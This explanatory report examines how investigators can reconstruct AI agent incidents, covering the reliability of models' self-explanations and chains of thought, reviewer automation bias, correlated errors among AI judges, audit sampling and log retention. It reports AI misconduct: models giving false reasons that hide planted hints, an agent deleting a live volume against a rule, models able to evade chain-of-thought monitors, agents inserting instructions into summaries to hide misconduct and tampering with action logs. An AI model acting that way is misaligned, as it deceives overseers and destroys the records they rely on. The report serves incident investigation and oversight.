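| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The hints usually worked, so the researchers knew why Einstein was missing. The models rarely gave that reason. Instead they said, for example, that they had wanted a diversity of fields or had preferred scientists who worked mainly in the 20th century. A reader without access to the chain of thought would have had little reason to doubt these explanations. The models were least likely to disclose the discreditable motive, the kind an incident investigator most needs to know about.

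The figures probably understate disclosure somewhat. An answer counted as disclosure only if it restated the planted reason and presented it as part of the model's own decision. The rates also seem to cover all 30,000 runs with a hint, including those where the expected item stayed on the list. That would matter most for DeepSeek-R1, which often kept the item despite the hint, and very little for the two Qwen models. List questions are far simpler than an agent's work on a live system.

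It is less clear why the models gave false reasons. Hao and colleagues describe the behaviour as concealment. They found that Qwen3-8B's internal activity during the invented explanations correlated (at up to 0.56) with a pattern associated with sycophancy, the tendency to please the user. That is suggestive, but a correlation in one small model does not establish an intention to hide anything. The models may instead have written the kind of reason that people usually give for such a list, which would still leave the investigator with a false account.

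Stated reasons can also change when behaviour does not. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents that worked in isolation with agents in a "broadcast" condition. The two groups failed at nearly the same rate but gave different explanations. Fatigue or depletion accounted for 13.4% of the isolated agents' reasons and 7.7% of the broadcast agents' reasons. Only agents in the broadcast condition blamed the example of their peers, in 5.0% of cases. The two groups may have failed equally often for different reasons. But software does not tire, so it is at least as likely that the agents gave whatever reasons their surroundings made plausible.

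The wording of the question may also contribute. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) selected 20 actions by a simulated power-grid controller that went in the wrong direction although its planner had a better option. The study then told a language model that each action was the controller's deliberate choice and asked it to explain the action. Earlier research had identified this framing as a cue for rationalisation. "Why did you decide to delete the database?" has the same flaw, because it assumes that there was a decision.

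### Can a model observe its own workings?

Models may have some access to their internal states, which would make their self-reports worth more than an outsider's guess. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), such access requires a report to be accurate and also grounded, which means that the report depends on the state it describes and would change if that state changed. For example, a model's description of itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, is accurate but not grounded if the model learned to say so in training and did not inspect its own design.

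An AI model's explanation of even simple arithmetic may not describe how it reached the answer. A model that has added 36 and 59 may explain that it added the units, carried the one and added the tens. Textbooks describe addition this way, so the model could give that explanation however it reached 95. Interpretability researchers, who study the computation inside models, have found that models can misdescribe how they calculate, as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* notes.

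To test whether a model's report is grounded in its internal state, researchers change that state and check whether the report changes with it. In concept injection, they add the activity pattern that represents a concept to the model's computation and ask whether the model detects anything unusual. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* concludes that models can report such changes accurately, but not consistently. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) altered the hidden state at one position in the text without changing the text itself. The model had to report whether there had been an intervention and, if so, where. The study also identified internal components that influence both answers, which is good evidence of a causal link between state and report.

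*Agentic Large Language Models* reviews research on whether models have private information about themselves and calls the evidence mixed. According to *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026), models have predicted their own behaviour better than other models could, which suggests they have some such information. But when researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

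Training can improve a model's reports on its internal states, but it can also produce reports that only seem to be based on those states. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary training on correct answers led models to rely on signals that were merely correlated with the state in question. They call this "causal bypass". For example, an agent that learned to report low confidence whenever a task was long would often be right, but its report would not be based on its confidence in that particular task. When Tang and colleagues altered the internal values and trained the models to report the altered ones, accuracy improved, particularly on unfamiliar data.

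*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes a direct test of whether a self-report and the behaviour it describes share a cause inside the model. Investigators could one day use such a test to decide which self-reports to trust. It requires access to the model's internals, which Crane, as a customer of Cursor, did not have. The experiments also concern small, well-defined states, such as a single planted concept. Success on these does not show that models can explain why an agent deleted a database after dozens of steps, which is much harder.

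### Reasoning written before the act

A model writes its chain of thought before it acts, so unlike a later explanation, the chain of thought cannot reflect knowledge of the damage or the wording of an investigator's question. It is also an input to the act, which a later explanation cannot be. The experiment by Hao and colleagues showed that the text a model writes while working can shape what it does next.

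A model's chain of thought can omit things that influenced its answer, even though the chain is itself an input to that answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a misleading cue in a prompt could change a model's answers without appearing in its stated reasoning. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues shortened or corrupted chains of thought and found that the effect on the answer varied by task. The models in both studies predate today's reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. In April 2025, Anthropic reported a test of two reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

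Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended this test to 12 open models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and again with six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another to a stolen answer key. If a model switched to the suggested answer, Young treated the hint as the cause. Models switched 10,276 times, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint each time.

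Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often. The type of hint mattered more than model size. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim that they had given the same answer before only 35.5% of the time.

These rates depend heavily on how the researcher measures them. A second grading method, which searched for key phrases and sent only unclear cases to three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6% on the same texts. For the professor hint, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%. One likely reason is that a chain of thought can mention the professor without indicating that the professor's opinion decided the answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's figure, and Young attributes the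 difference partly to more explicit hints. An investigator therefore can't use any of these numbers as a measure of how reliable a particular agent's reasoning is.

Comparing a model's reasoning with its final answer is more useful here. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) used a keyword search on the same models' chains of thought and answers, covering 10,506 cases where the model had followed the hint. Words related to the hint appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases, in both places in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93.0% of its chains of thought and in none of its 819 answers.

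Keyword searches are crude, since a long text may contain "source" or "evaluation" by chance, and nobody had asked the models to explain their answers. Still, the difference is large and almost entirely in one direction. An investigator who has only what the agent told its user will miss much of what the chain of thought would have revealed. This is often the case with closed models because outsiders usually cannot see the full reasoning text, which is why Hao and colleagues left them out of their experiment.

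If a chain of thought names a rule and plans a way around it, and the agent then carries out the plan, that is strong evidence about the cause. A chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it is much weaker evidence of an innocent mistake, because roughly one influenced answer in eight in Young's search left no trace in either text.

Even a model's reasoning text, the stronger kind of evidence, may be getting less reliable. In mid-2025, researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere argued in a joint paper that this text, known as the chain of thought, was a valuable but "fragile" means of watching AI agents, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported in its model card a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect a model's relevant behaviour from its reasoning text. The Stack reported that Astra scored significantly lower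 than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths. A related score, for how far a model can control its reasoning text, rose from 16.1% to 60.9%, according to Forkast.

OpenAI wrote that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, though this finding came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade them. It also reported that it had seen no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking text, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. An investigator should therefore give less weight to a clean chain of thought from Astra than to one from an older model, although the results do not show that Astra disguises its reasoning in normal use.

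### Which parts can be checked

The answer that Crane published contains several kinds of statement, and they need different checks.

| Statement in the agent's answer | What would test it |
|---|---|
| It deleted a volume | Railway's record of the request |
| Nobody had asked it to | The user's messages in the transcript |
| It had not read Railway's documentation | The list of pages and files the agent opened |
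| It broke a written rule | The text of the rule |
| It guessed that only staging would be affected | Reasoning text from before the act, and reruns |
| It wanted to "fix" the credential mismatch | Reasoning text from before the act, and reruns |

Someone with the records can test the first four statements in minutes. This check is worthwhile because a confession can overstate the agent's fault. The rule the agent quoted prohibits destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code. The agent deleted a storage volume through Railway's interface, which arguably broke the rule's purpose but not its wording. Crane's conclusion that the agent admitted to violating every safety rule goes further than the quoted text supports.

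Statements about files and commands are useful even when they come from the system that failed, because they help the investigator decide where to look. In September 2026, a coding agent told a developer, "I broke something." According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, it had been clearing a test folder that contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location. The agent followed them and deleted 48,218 live files. Anyone with access to the computer can inspect the cleanup command and see where the junctions lead. The project's git index, which lists its filenames, also survived, so the developer could compare it with the remaining files.

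The developer whose session changed models in August got an explanation that did not depend on the agent's motives, or on whether it was careless or hurried. His agent was testing whether a script would refuse to delete his home directory. Tom's Hardware explained that the script correctly identified the danger, but the test then ran a cleanup step that used the same variable name, so the cleanup deleted the directory. A programmer can find the repeated name in the code and change it.

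The last two statements in the table concern what the agent expected and wanted. The agent's reasoning text from before the deletion supports the confession if it includes the guess about staging. Without such text, asking the agent again will only produce another answer from the same record, and a consistent answer may mean only that the record strongly suggests it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that reading a finished transcript cannot separate a cause from something that occurred alongside it, so the suspected cause needs a counterfactual test. Until someone runs that test, a motive in a self-report is a hypothesis, even when the agent presents it as a confession.

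## Does review by people or by a second AI system catch a wrong account?

Having an engineer or a second language model read an automated account is cheaper than rerunning the incident. Either will catch some errors, but both tend to miss more than an organisation might expect, because people often accept what software shows them and different models often make the same mistakes.

### How organisations check accounts now

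Datadog's postmortem tool marked its text as a draft, displayed it differently from human writing, and left an engineer to edit it and take responsibility for it. Important statements carried citations, for example to a particular Slack message, so that the engineer could check the source. Further calls to a language model checked the facts and removed repetition. Le and colleagues also compared the tool's drafts with human postmortems of the same incidents, but acknowledged that they could not be sure the human versions were more accurate. They considered the first release better suited to incidents of low and medium severity.

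Citations help most with claims about what happened. Suppose an account says that a software release at 10:02 caused a database to run out of connections, and links to the release record. The link confirms that the release happened at 10:02, but not that it caused the problem. A link to a chat message confirms only what a responder believed when writing it.

Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which operates driverless mining trucks, has tried a more automated process. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow in which several AI analysts propose causes for the same failure. For each hypothesis, the analyst must list evidence against it or state that none was found, and ordinary code rejects entries that do not follow the format. A separate model rates the remaining hypotheses, and engineers check the top few in order. The team tested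 the workflow on 12 solved incidents. For each one, they restored the truck's code to its state just before the repair and withheld all later information so that the software could not look up the answer.

### What people do with a draft

In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (2025), Kramer, Rosique and colleagues from Google's security staff tested how well people correct automated accounts. They recruited 18 analysts and used 50 closed incidents. Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised the investigators' notes on each incident in two or three sentences. Analysts read the notes and compared the AI summary with the one a colleague had written at the time. They reported factual errors in the AI summary in 42% of 211 comparisons and missing details in 35%. One summary gave an incident's internal codename as the name of the malware, and another wrongly described the team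 as working with the manufacturer.

The analysts could not always tell from the writing which version came from software. One complained of "many hallucinations" in a summary that a person had written.

In the next experiment, analysts edited 75 AI drafts and reported correcting at least one fact in 59% of them. Two new analysts then compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries. They preferred the edited drafts in 77% of 150 comparisons and found the two equally good in another 11%. This is good evidence that editing produces a useful summary, but the comparison didn't measure how many errors remained, and Kramer and colleagues warn that tired reviewers may miss some. Newer models probably make fewer factual errors, which could also make reviewers less alert to those that remain.

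People reviewing drafts during ordinary work behave somewhat differently. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied a university's security operations centre, where analysts decide whether alerts point to real attacks. An AI "companion" gathered the evidence for an alert and drafted the report that closes the ticket. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 live tickets between April and July 2026, and the researchers compared each draft with the report the analyst filed.

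The analysts mostly kept a draft nearly whole or discarded it. On 59 tickets, the filed report scored at least 95% for text similarity to the draft. On 28, it scored below 75%. Even a report written from scratch scored about 50%, because it named the same machines and addresses. The analysts still exercised judgement, changing the companion's verdict on a third of tickets and deleting its recommended action on 34. They kept nearly as much of the remaining text on those 34 tickets as on the others.

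A reviewer of a reconstruction who concentrates on the verdict may correct a wrong conclusion but leave a wrong sequence of events in place. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, models that named the right faulty service often drew the wrong links between services. A reviewer who checked only which service was named would have approved those accounts.

The analysts also deleted the companion's statements of uncertainty from 26 tickets. They often had information the companion lacked. Of the 40 alerts the companion marked as uncertain, they closed 26 as harmless, and 15 of those involved the same kind of network tunnel, which students commonly set up on their own devices. But later readers of such a report will not learn that there was a doubt or why the analyst dismissed it. A system such as JustDiag, which keeps rival explanations on record, would lose that advantage if its users edited its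 reports in the same way.

The study does not establish how often the analysts approved a wrong account, because nobody investigated the tickets a second time. On seven tickets, the companion reported an attack and the analyst disagreed. The researchers judged that the companion was clearly wrong on one of them and that either conclusion was defensible on the other six. In the clear error, which the analyst caught, the companion reported that a malware sample had been on the computer in question, when the alert's reference section had mentioned it only as background.

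### Justified and unjustified trust

To measure how often reviewers accept wrong advice, researchers have to know which advice is wrong. Much of this research is in medicine, where they can plant errors in cases with a known answer. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a study of AI agents, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside AI suggestions. The suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Even very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

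This tendency to rely on automated output and discount evidence against it is called automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a review of earlier research, distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when an engineer accepts the wrong root cause. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem that the software did not flag, such as a second cause missing from the account. Omissions are harder to notice in a written report because nothing in the text is false.

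The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work or if they held favourable views of AI. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice lowered accuracy whether or not the label attributed it to an AI. Datadog marks AI text, which shows engineers what to check, but this result suggests that the marking alone will not make them check it.

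Automation bias may be weaker when experts review work in their own field. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The four that did not all used experts doing tasks from their own field. Most of the nine used people with little stake in the answer, such as paid online workers, or experts on unfamiliar tasks. The other three used experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker bias. An engineer who reviews a failure in their own system is closer to those experts than to the online workers. But the mammogram readers were also experts doing a familiar task and still showed the bias, so expertise seems to reduce it without removing it.

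People may stop checking a system's accounts once they come to trust it. A security practitioner interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) described colleagues who find that a language model works well and "at one point, they skip the review". An interview doesn't show how common this is, but it could plausibly happen wherever a person has to read hundreds of mostly correct drafts.

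Explanations from an AI system can increase over-reliance on it, according to the research that *Trusting the Tool* reviews, though companies often use them to try to earn trust. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. If the software says that a cache failure caused an outage, a query that the engineer can run in ten seconds makes the claim easier to check, but a paragraph explaining it does not.

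At first, the companion reported its search results as text, and the university's analysts were reluctant to use them even when they were correct. The researchers then added screenshots of the pages it had found. Median reuse of the drafts was 50.0% on the three tickets before the change and 96.7% on the 105 after it, but three tickets are too few for a fair comparison. The analysts still had a sound reason for trusting the screenshots. A separate tool captured them, and the model could produce only text, so it could not invent one.

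A screenshot supports only the claim it depicts, but good evidence for one claim can make a reader too confident in the next. In the malware case, the companion had looked up the sample in a public database. A screenshot of that page would have been genuine, but it would not have shown whether the malware had been on the computer.

Studies of debugging also give reason not to judge an explanation by how satisfied people are with it. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), programmers rated AI-written error messages above Python's standard ones on several measures, but did not fix significantly more bugs or fix them faster. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), programmers without AI help solved more debugging tasks correctly, and fewer incorrectly, than those with it. According to the study, its data are too coarse to conclude that AI help does harm. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered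 Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a field deployment in which a tool that explained its outputs was little used and did not make analysts more accurate.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer does reduce over-reliance. For an incident, the reviewing engineer would read the main logs and write down a suspected cause before opening the AI's draft. This uses up some of the time the software saved, so a busy team would probably be tempted to drop the step.

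### Writing as a way to understand

Writing an account of an incident can expose errors, and a person who only reviews a finished account skips that work. Lorin Hochstein, who writes the blog Surfing Complexity, makes this argument in *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* (June 2026). He accepts using a language model to gather data for a report but objects to using it to write the report, because engineers who must explain an incident in their own words discover where the explanation does not fit the evidence. Readers who don't know the details find a model's account plausible and move on, even if it includes a nonexistent connection between two systems or omits an interaction that mattered. Hochstein also doubts that people who use a model to save effort will put much effort into checking its work.

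He considers this more dangerous than using AI to write code or diagnose a live outage. Wrong code can fail a test, and a wrong diagnosis leaves the service broken, but a wrong report has no such immediate consequence. The model will also not talk to the people involved, who may know things that no log recorded.

One of the Google analysts described the same benefit, telling the researchers that writing a summary "forces me to zoom out of the details of a case" and is the moment to check that every question from the start of the case has an answer. Datadog's team designed its tool with a similar concern in mind, that engineers who took the draft as final would miss what they could learn from the incident. *Trusting the Tool* also cites research on office work in which people given fluent AI assistance felt strongly that they understood but learned the least.

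The usual reply is that automation frees time for analysis, but neither the university's results nor Google's show that analysts spent the time they saved on deeper investigation. Kramer and colleagues say automation could free this time, but also that the industry may want analysts to keep doing the thinking that a summary requires. At the university, the companion saved its most frequent users an estimated 30 to 50% of their time per ticket, although the comparison relied on the analysts' own estimates of how long manual work took. At Google, editing a draft took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference was not statistically significant.

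The reply is more convincing for routine incidents. Most of the university's alerts were harmless, and analysts spent much of each shift copying values from one browser tab to another. An analyst learns little from writing up the hundredth such alert by hand. But when an agent has done something nobody expected, the main purpose of the report is to understand the failure, and a team could receive an accurate automated account without understanding its own system any better.

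Gathering evidence and writing the report are less separate than Hochstein suggests, because software that selects the evidence has already influenced the conclusion. An engineer who writes carefully from incomplete logs may produce a coherent account that is wrong. Hochstein is right that a report has no automatic test like those for code, but an organisation can still test particular claims by checking the original records or rerunning the incident.

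### Two checkers, one mistake

Adding a second model seems like an easy way to catch wrong accounts that the first reviewer missed. Suppose each of two checkers misses 20% of wrong accounts. If their misses are independent, then out of 1,000 wrong accounts, the first checker misses 200 and the second catches 160 of those, so both miss 40, or 4%.

Two checkers together catch fewer wrong accounts if they find the same accounts difficult. Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, which is 0 if the checkers' misses are independent and 1 if they always miss the same accounts. For two checkers with the same miss rate p and correlation r, the chance that both miss a wrong account is p² + r × p × (1 − p). With p = 0.2 and r = 0.6, this is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.136, so 136 of 1,000 wrong accounts get through, compared with 40 if the misses were independent. The second checker catches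 only 64 of the 200 that the first one missed.

A correlation of 0.6 between errors is realistic for today's leading models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave language models pairs of answers and asked which was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, yet the average correlation between their errors was 0.56 on one dataset and 0.60 on another. On the first dataset, each model was right 91 to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

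The researchers also converted correlation into an effective number of votes, n / (1 + (n − 1) × r), for n judges with an average correlation of r. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent votes. The table gives results for the same 400 pairs of answers.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
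|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, built from five small open models | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and five small open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

More effective votes do not guarantee a better decision. The ten small-model judges provided more independent evidence than the three leading models but were far less accurate. Choosing a reviewer from another company also did little by itself to reduce correlation. Across all six leading models, pairs from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models.

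A leading model and a small open one shared far fewer errors than two leading models did, with an average correlation of 0.07. This can make a weaker model the better second checker. If the first checker misses 20% of wrong accounts and a small model misses 35%, a correlation of 0.07 means that both miss about 8.3%. If the second checker is instead a leading model that also misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.56, both miss about 13.0%. The small model would also raise more false alarms, so people would have to investigate more correct accounts.

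A second model may approve a wrong account partly because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. When one model graded another, it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given that answer itself, so it overrated models weaker than itself. If an account wrongly blames a configuration file, a reviewing model that would have blamed the same file is likely to approve it.

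Adding reviewers does not necessarily catch a wrong account. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) reported that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not reliably select it.

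*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports the closest of these tests to checking an account. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, much as a reviewer judges whether a claim follows from a log entry. Their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so some of the shared "errors" may involve sentences that people also read differently. Kohli estimated that difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall on this dataset.

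None of these experiments used incident reconstructions, so the correlation for that task could be higher or lower. The same arithmetic applies to people, because an engineer who reads the software's draft before the logs is likely to miss some of what the software missed.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Some diagnosis systems treat agreement between AI analysts as a sign that an explanation is right. Volvo's workflow ranks a hypothesis higher if several analysts reach it separately. The analysts work in separate sessions and use different established techniques. One builds a fault tree, which breaks a failure down into the conditions that could produce it, while another traces the code. Their methods are therefore somewhat independent, but they all run on Claude Sonnet 5 and start from the same summary of the truck's recording. They can search the logs for more information, though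 an error in the summary could still mislead all of them.

One of the 12 test incidents shows a benefit of keeping analysts apart and a drawback of ranking hypotheses by how many analysts find them. A truck with a reduced speed limit stopped at the edge of a ramp beside a forbidden drop, and in some repeated runs drove onto it. The truck's software searched for undrivable ground only below a certain speed, and the truck had briefly exceeded its limit, which switched the search off. The person who filed the ticket had seen the truck exceed the limit and blamed the speed control. A single AI agent that read the full ticket followed this theory in all three of its hypotheses. The workflow showed the theory to only one analyst, and a different analyst found the real cause. The workflow ranked that cause third because no other analyst had found it.

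At least one human expert accepted an explanation in nine of the 12 incidents. In eight of those nine, the highest-ranked accepted explanation came from more than one analyst. That alone does not show that agreement between analysts is a good sign, since rejected explanations may also have come from more than one analyst. For one expert, the top-ranked explanation was acceptable in seven of nine incidents, compared with 4.7 expected from a random order. For the other expert, the ranking did no better than chance. Twelve incidents are too few for either result to be conclusive.

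The two experts also disagreed about which explanations were right. Both knew how engineers had eventually repaired each fault, yet one accepted an explanation in nine incidents and the other in only four. AI judges did not resolve the disagreement. Claude Sonnet 5, which had also written the explanations, accepted them in the same nine incidents as the more lenient expert, while GPT-5.6 Terra accepted them in five. Volvo could have reported a success rate of 75% or 42% depending on which model it chose as the judge.

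An AI investigator can make the same mistake when it weighs the outputs of its tools. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) gave language models the outputs of several tools that classify network traffic, some of which had been corrupted. When the models accepted a corrupted result, 95% of their explanations cited the number of tools that agreed. Some models also received a score from a check that compared each case with similar known ones. In 307 cases, the model adopted the wrong label even though the score supported the right one, and 88% of the explanations cited the check as support for the wrong label. A fixed rule using the same score never adopted a corrupted result.

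That result matters for any reviewer who relies on citations, because the models cited real evidence but misreported which conclusion it supported. Where a program can compare a number in an account with the number in the record, that comparison is a better check than another model's opinion.

### Checking a sample

None of these checks measures how often an organisation's accounts are wrong. The organisation can estimate this by taking a random sample of finished accounts and reinvestigating those incidents from the original records. Kramer and colleagues suggest a version of this in which analysts regularly review a sample of summaries written with and without AI help. Comparing the two groups would also show whether the software makes more errors than the people it assists.

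Suppose a company has 2,000 automated accounts from the past year, checks 60 at random and finds that 6 are wrong. The estimated error rate is 10%, but because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 20%, so roughly 100 to 400 accounts may be wrong. If the company checked 240 accounts and found 24 wrong, the interval would narrow to about 7% to 14%. Even if the first 60 accounts had all been right, an error rate of nearly 5% would have been possible.

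The interval allows for chance in which accounts were sampled, but not for errors that the auditors miss. If they catch only 80% of wrong accounts, finding 6 suggests that the sample contained about 7.5, a rate of 12.5%. Auditors who use the same model that wrote the accounts may miss the errors that the model cannot recognise. They should therefore reach their own finding before they open the account. The company can also measure their catch rate by secretly including some accounts that it knows to be wrong, as the researchers did with the mammograms.

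A random sample contains few of the most serious incidents. If 20 of a company's 2,000 incidents caused serious harm, a random sample of 60 would include fewer than one of them on average. The company would do better to investigate all 20 and sample the rest.

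## Can the records behind a reconstruction be trusted?

Reinvestigating an incident from the original records can expose an error in the account, but not an error in the records. In the example of the deleted customer database, the engineer found a 14:06 warning that the agent had left out of its answer. The engineer would have missed it if the server had already overwritten its log. If the warning had come from a machine whose clock ran two minutes fast, the engineer might have placed it after the deletion. And if the agent could edit the log, it might have removed the warning.

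AI agents sometimes write part of their own record. Because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, an agent on a long task may summarise its earlier work and continue from the summary. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased research model had inserted unrelated instructions into 27 such summaries, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. During the training of the GPT-5.6 series, several copies of a model had also inserted instructions to hide mistakes or misconduct from the user. A company that kept only the summaries to save storage would have no way to check the agent's account of events.

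Agents also tampered with records during the July attack on Hugging Face by changing some action logs they could access. Redwood Research did not see them alter the source of the transcripts. A small fraction of the activity was missing from the data METR (2026) examined.

Secondary records can be wrong by years. The OECD's incident monitor, which draws on news articles, has two AI-generated summaries of an event in which OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki in May and June 2026. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (OECD, 2026) gives the start as May 2023, while *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (OECD, 2026) gives it as spring 2024. A diagnosis tool that relied on either date would search the wrong year's logs and identify the wrong generation of models as the likely cause.

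### What to keep, and for how long

Ezell and colleagues distinguish between what an incident report should include from the start and what a developer should keep in case investigators ask for it. Much of the second group is too sensitive to publish because it contains users' data or trade secrets.

| Records | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted extracts, such as tool results that reveal nothing about the user | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with timestamps, location and anonymised user and session identifiers |
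| System documentation | Links to public documents, the exact model and system version, and settings such as the random seed | Training methods and data, details of components, evaluation results, and a log of changes for each new version |
| Tool information | The tool's name, version, instructions, possible actions and access requirements | Each attempted action, what the tool returned, how the agent got access, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

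The tool's state is easy to overlook because it may not appear in the transcript. Suppose a shopping agent orders two printers when its user wanted one. The transcript contains a single "add to cart" command and a single purchase. If the cart already held a printer from an earlier session, investigators can explain the second one only with a record of the cart's contents before the run. Only users can provide some of this information, such as the permissions they gave an agent or the software on their computers. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to share it voluntarily, as many software companies do with crash reports.

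They propose that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an incident needs further investigation. Developers could also keep logs longer from the start where an incident is more likely or would do more damage, for example when an agent helps with financial decisions, makes purchases through a person's accounts or reads material about weapons.

If the default retention period is short, logs may expire before anyone notices the incident. A longer period costs more and puts more personal data at risk of theft or misuse. Some customers have agreements under which OpenAI or Anthropic stores nothing by default, so a full investigation of their incidents may be impossible. Ezell and colleagues would restrict who can get such an agreement, which seems sensible for agents that can spend money or delete data. Some laws require certain logs, but these may not include everything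 an investigator needs.

### Who can see what

An investigator's conclusions also depend on which records they can obtain. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) illustrates this with an invented case. A financial advice firm uses another company's AI agent, which spends several weeks steering clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm, the company that provides the model and an outside regulator each investigate.

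| Access | Investigator in the example | Evidence within reach | What the investigator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's provider | The model's weights (the numbers that define it), its training data, and its configuration | With high confidence, that poisoned training examples caused the steering |
| Grey-box | The advice firm | Logs, prompts, tool calls, and the documents the agent could search | With medium confidence, that a suspect document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the policy checks ran as configured |
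| Black-box | The regulator | Inputs, outputs and timing | With low confidence, that the behaviour was systematic, but not whether the model or its inputs caused it |

Investigators often have only partial access. They may have the weights but not the training data, or the logs but not the prompts. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their framework as a starting point that nobody has validated on a collection of real investigations, so its confidence levels rest on reasoned judgement rather than measured error rates. They also caution that methods for tracing behaviour to particular training examples are approximate and can suggest a cause but not prove it.

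In this example, the provider has the best access of any investigator, but it also has the most to lose from the findings, since its training data may have caused the harm. A regulator therefore needs some of the same access to test those findings.

Even with access, the regulator may be examining the wrong model. Providers can update or retire a model without telling anyone, and in the invented case the regulator learns of an update only after recording the version name it had been given. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model version, settings and searchable documents that produced it. They list this as a missing capability, so investigators outside the provider usually have to rely on the provider to tell them which version they are testing.

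### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect the shortest-lived evidence first, starting with a machine's memory and ending with archived files. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an equivalent order for AI systems.

| Order | Evidence | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calculations in the memory of the AI chips | Later work may overwrite them within a single request, and current tools can rarely recover them |
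| 2 | The full text assembled for the model, including instructions and retrieved documents | It usually vanishes with the request unless software logs it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Only a capture that is already running can record them |
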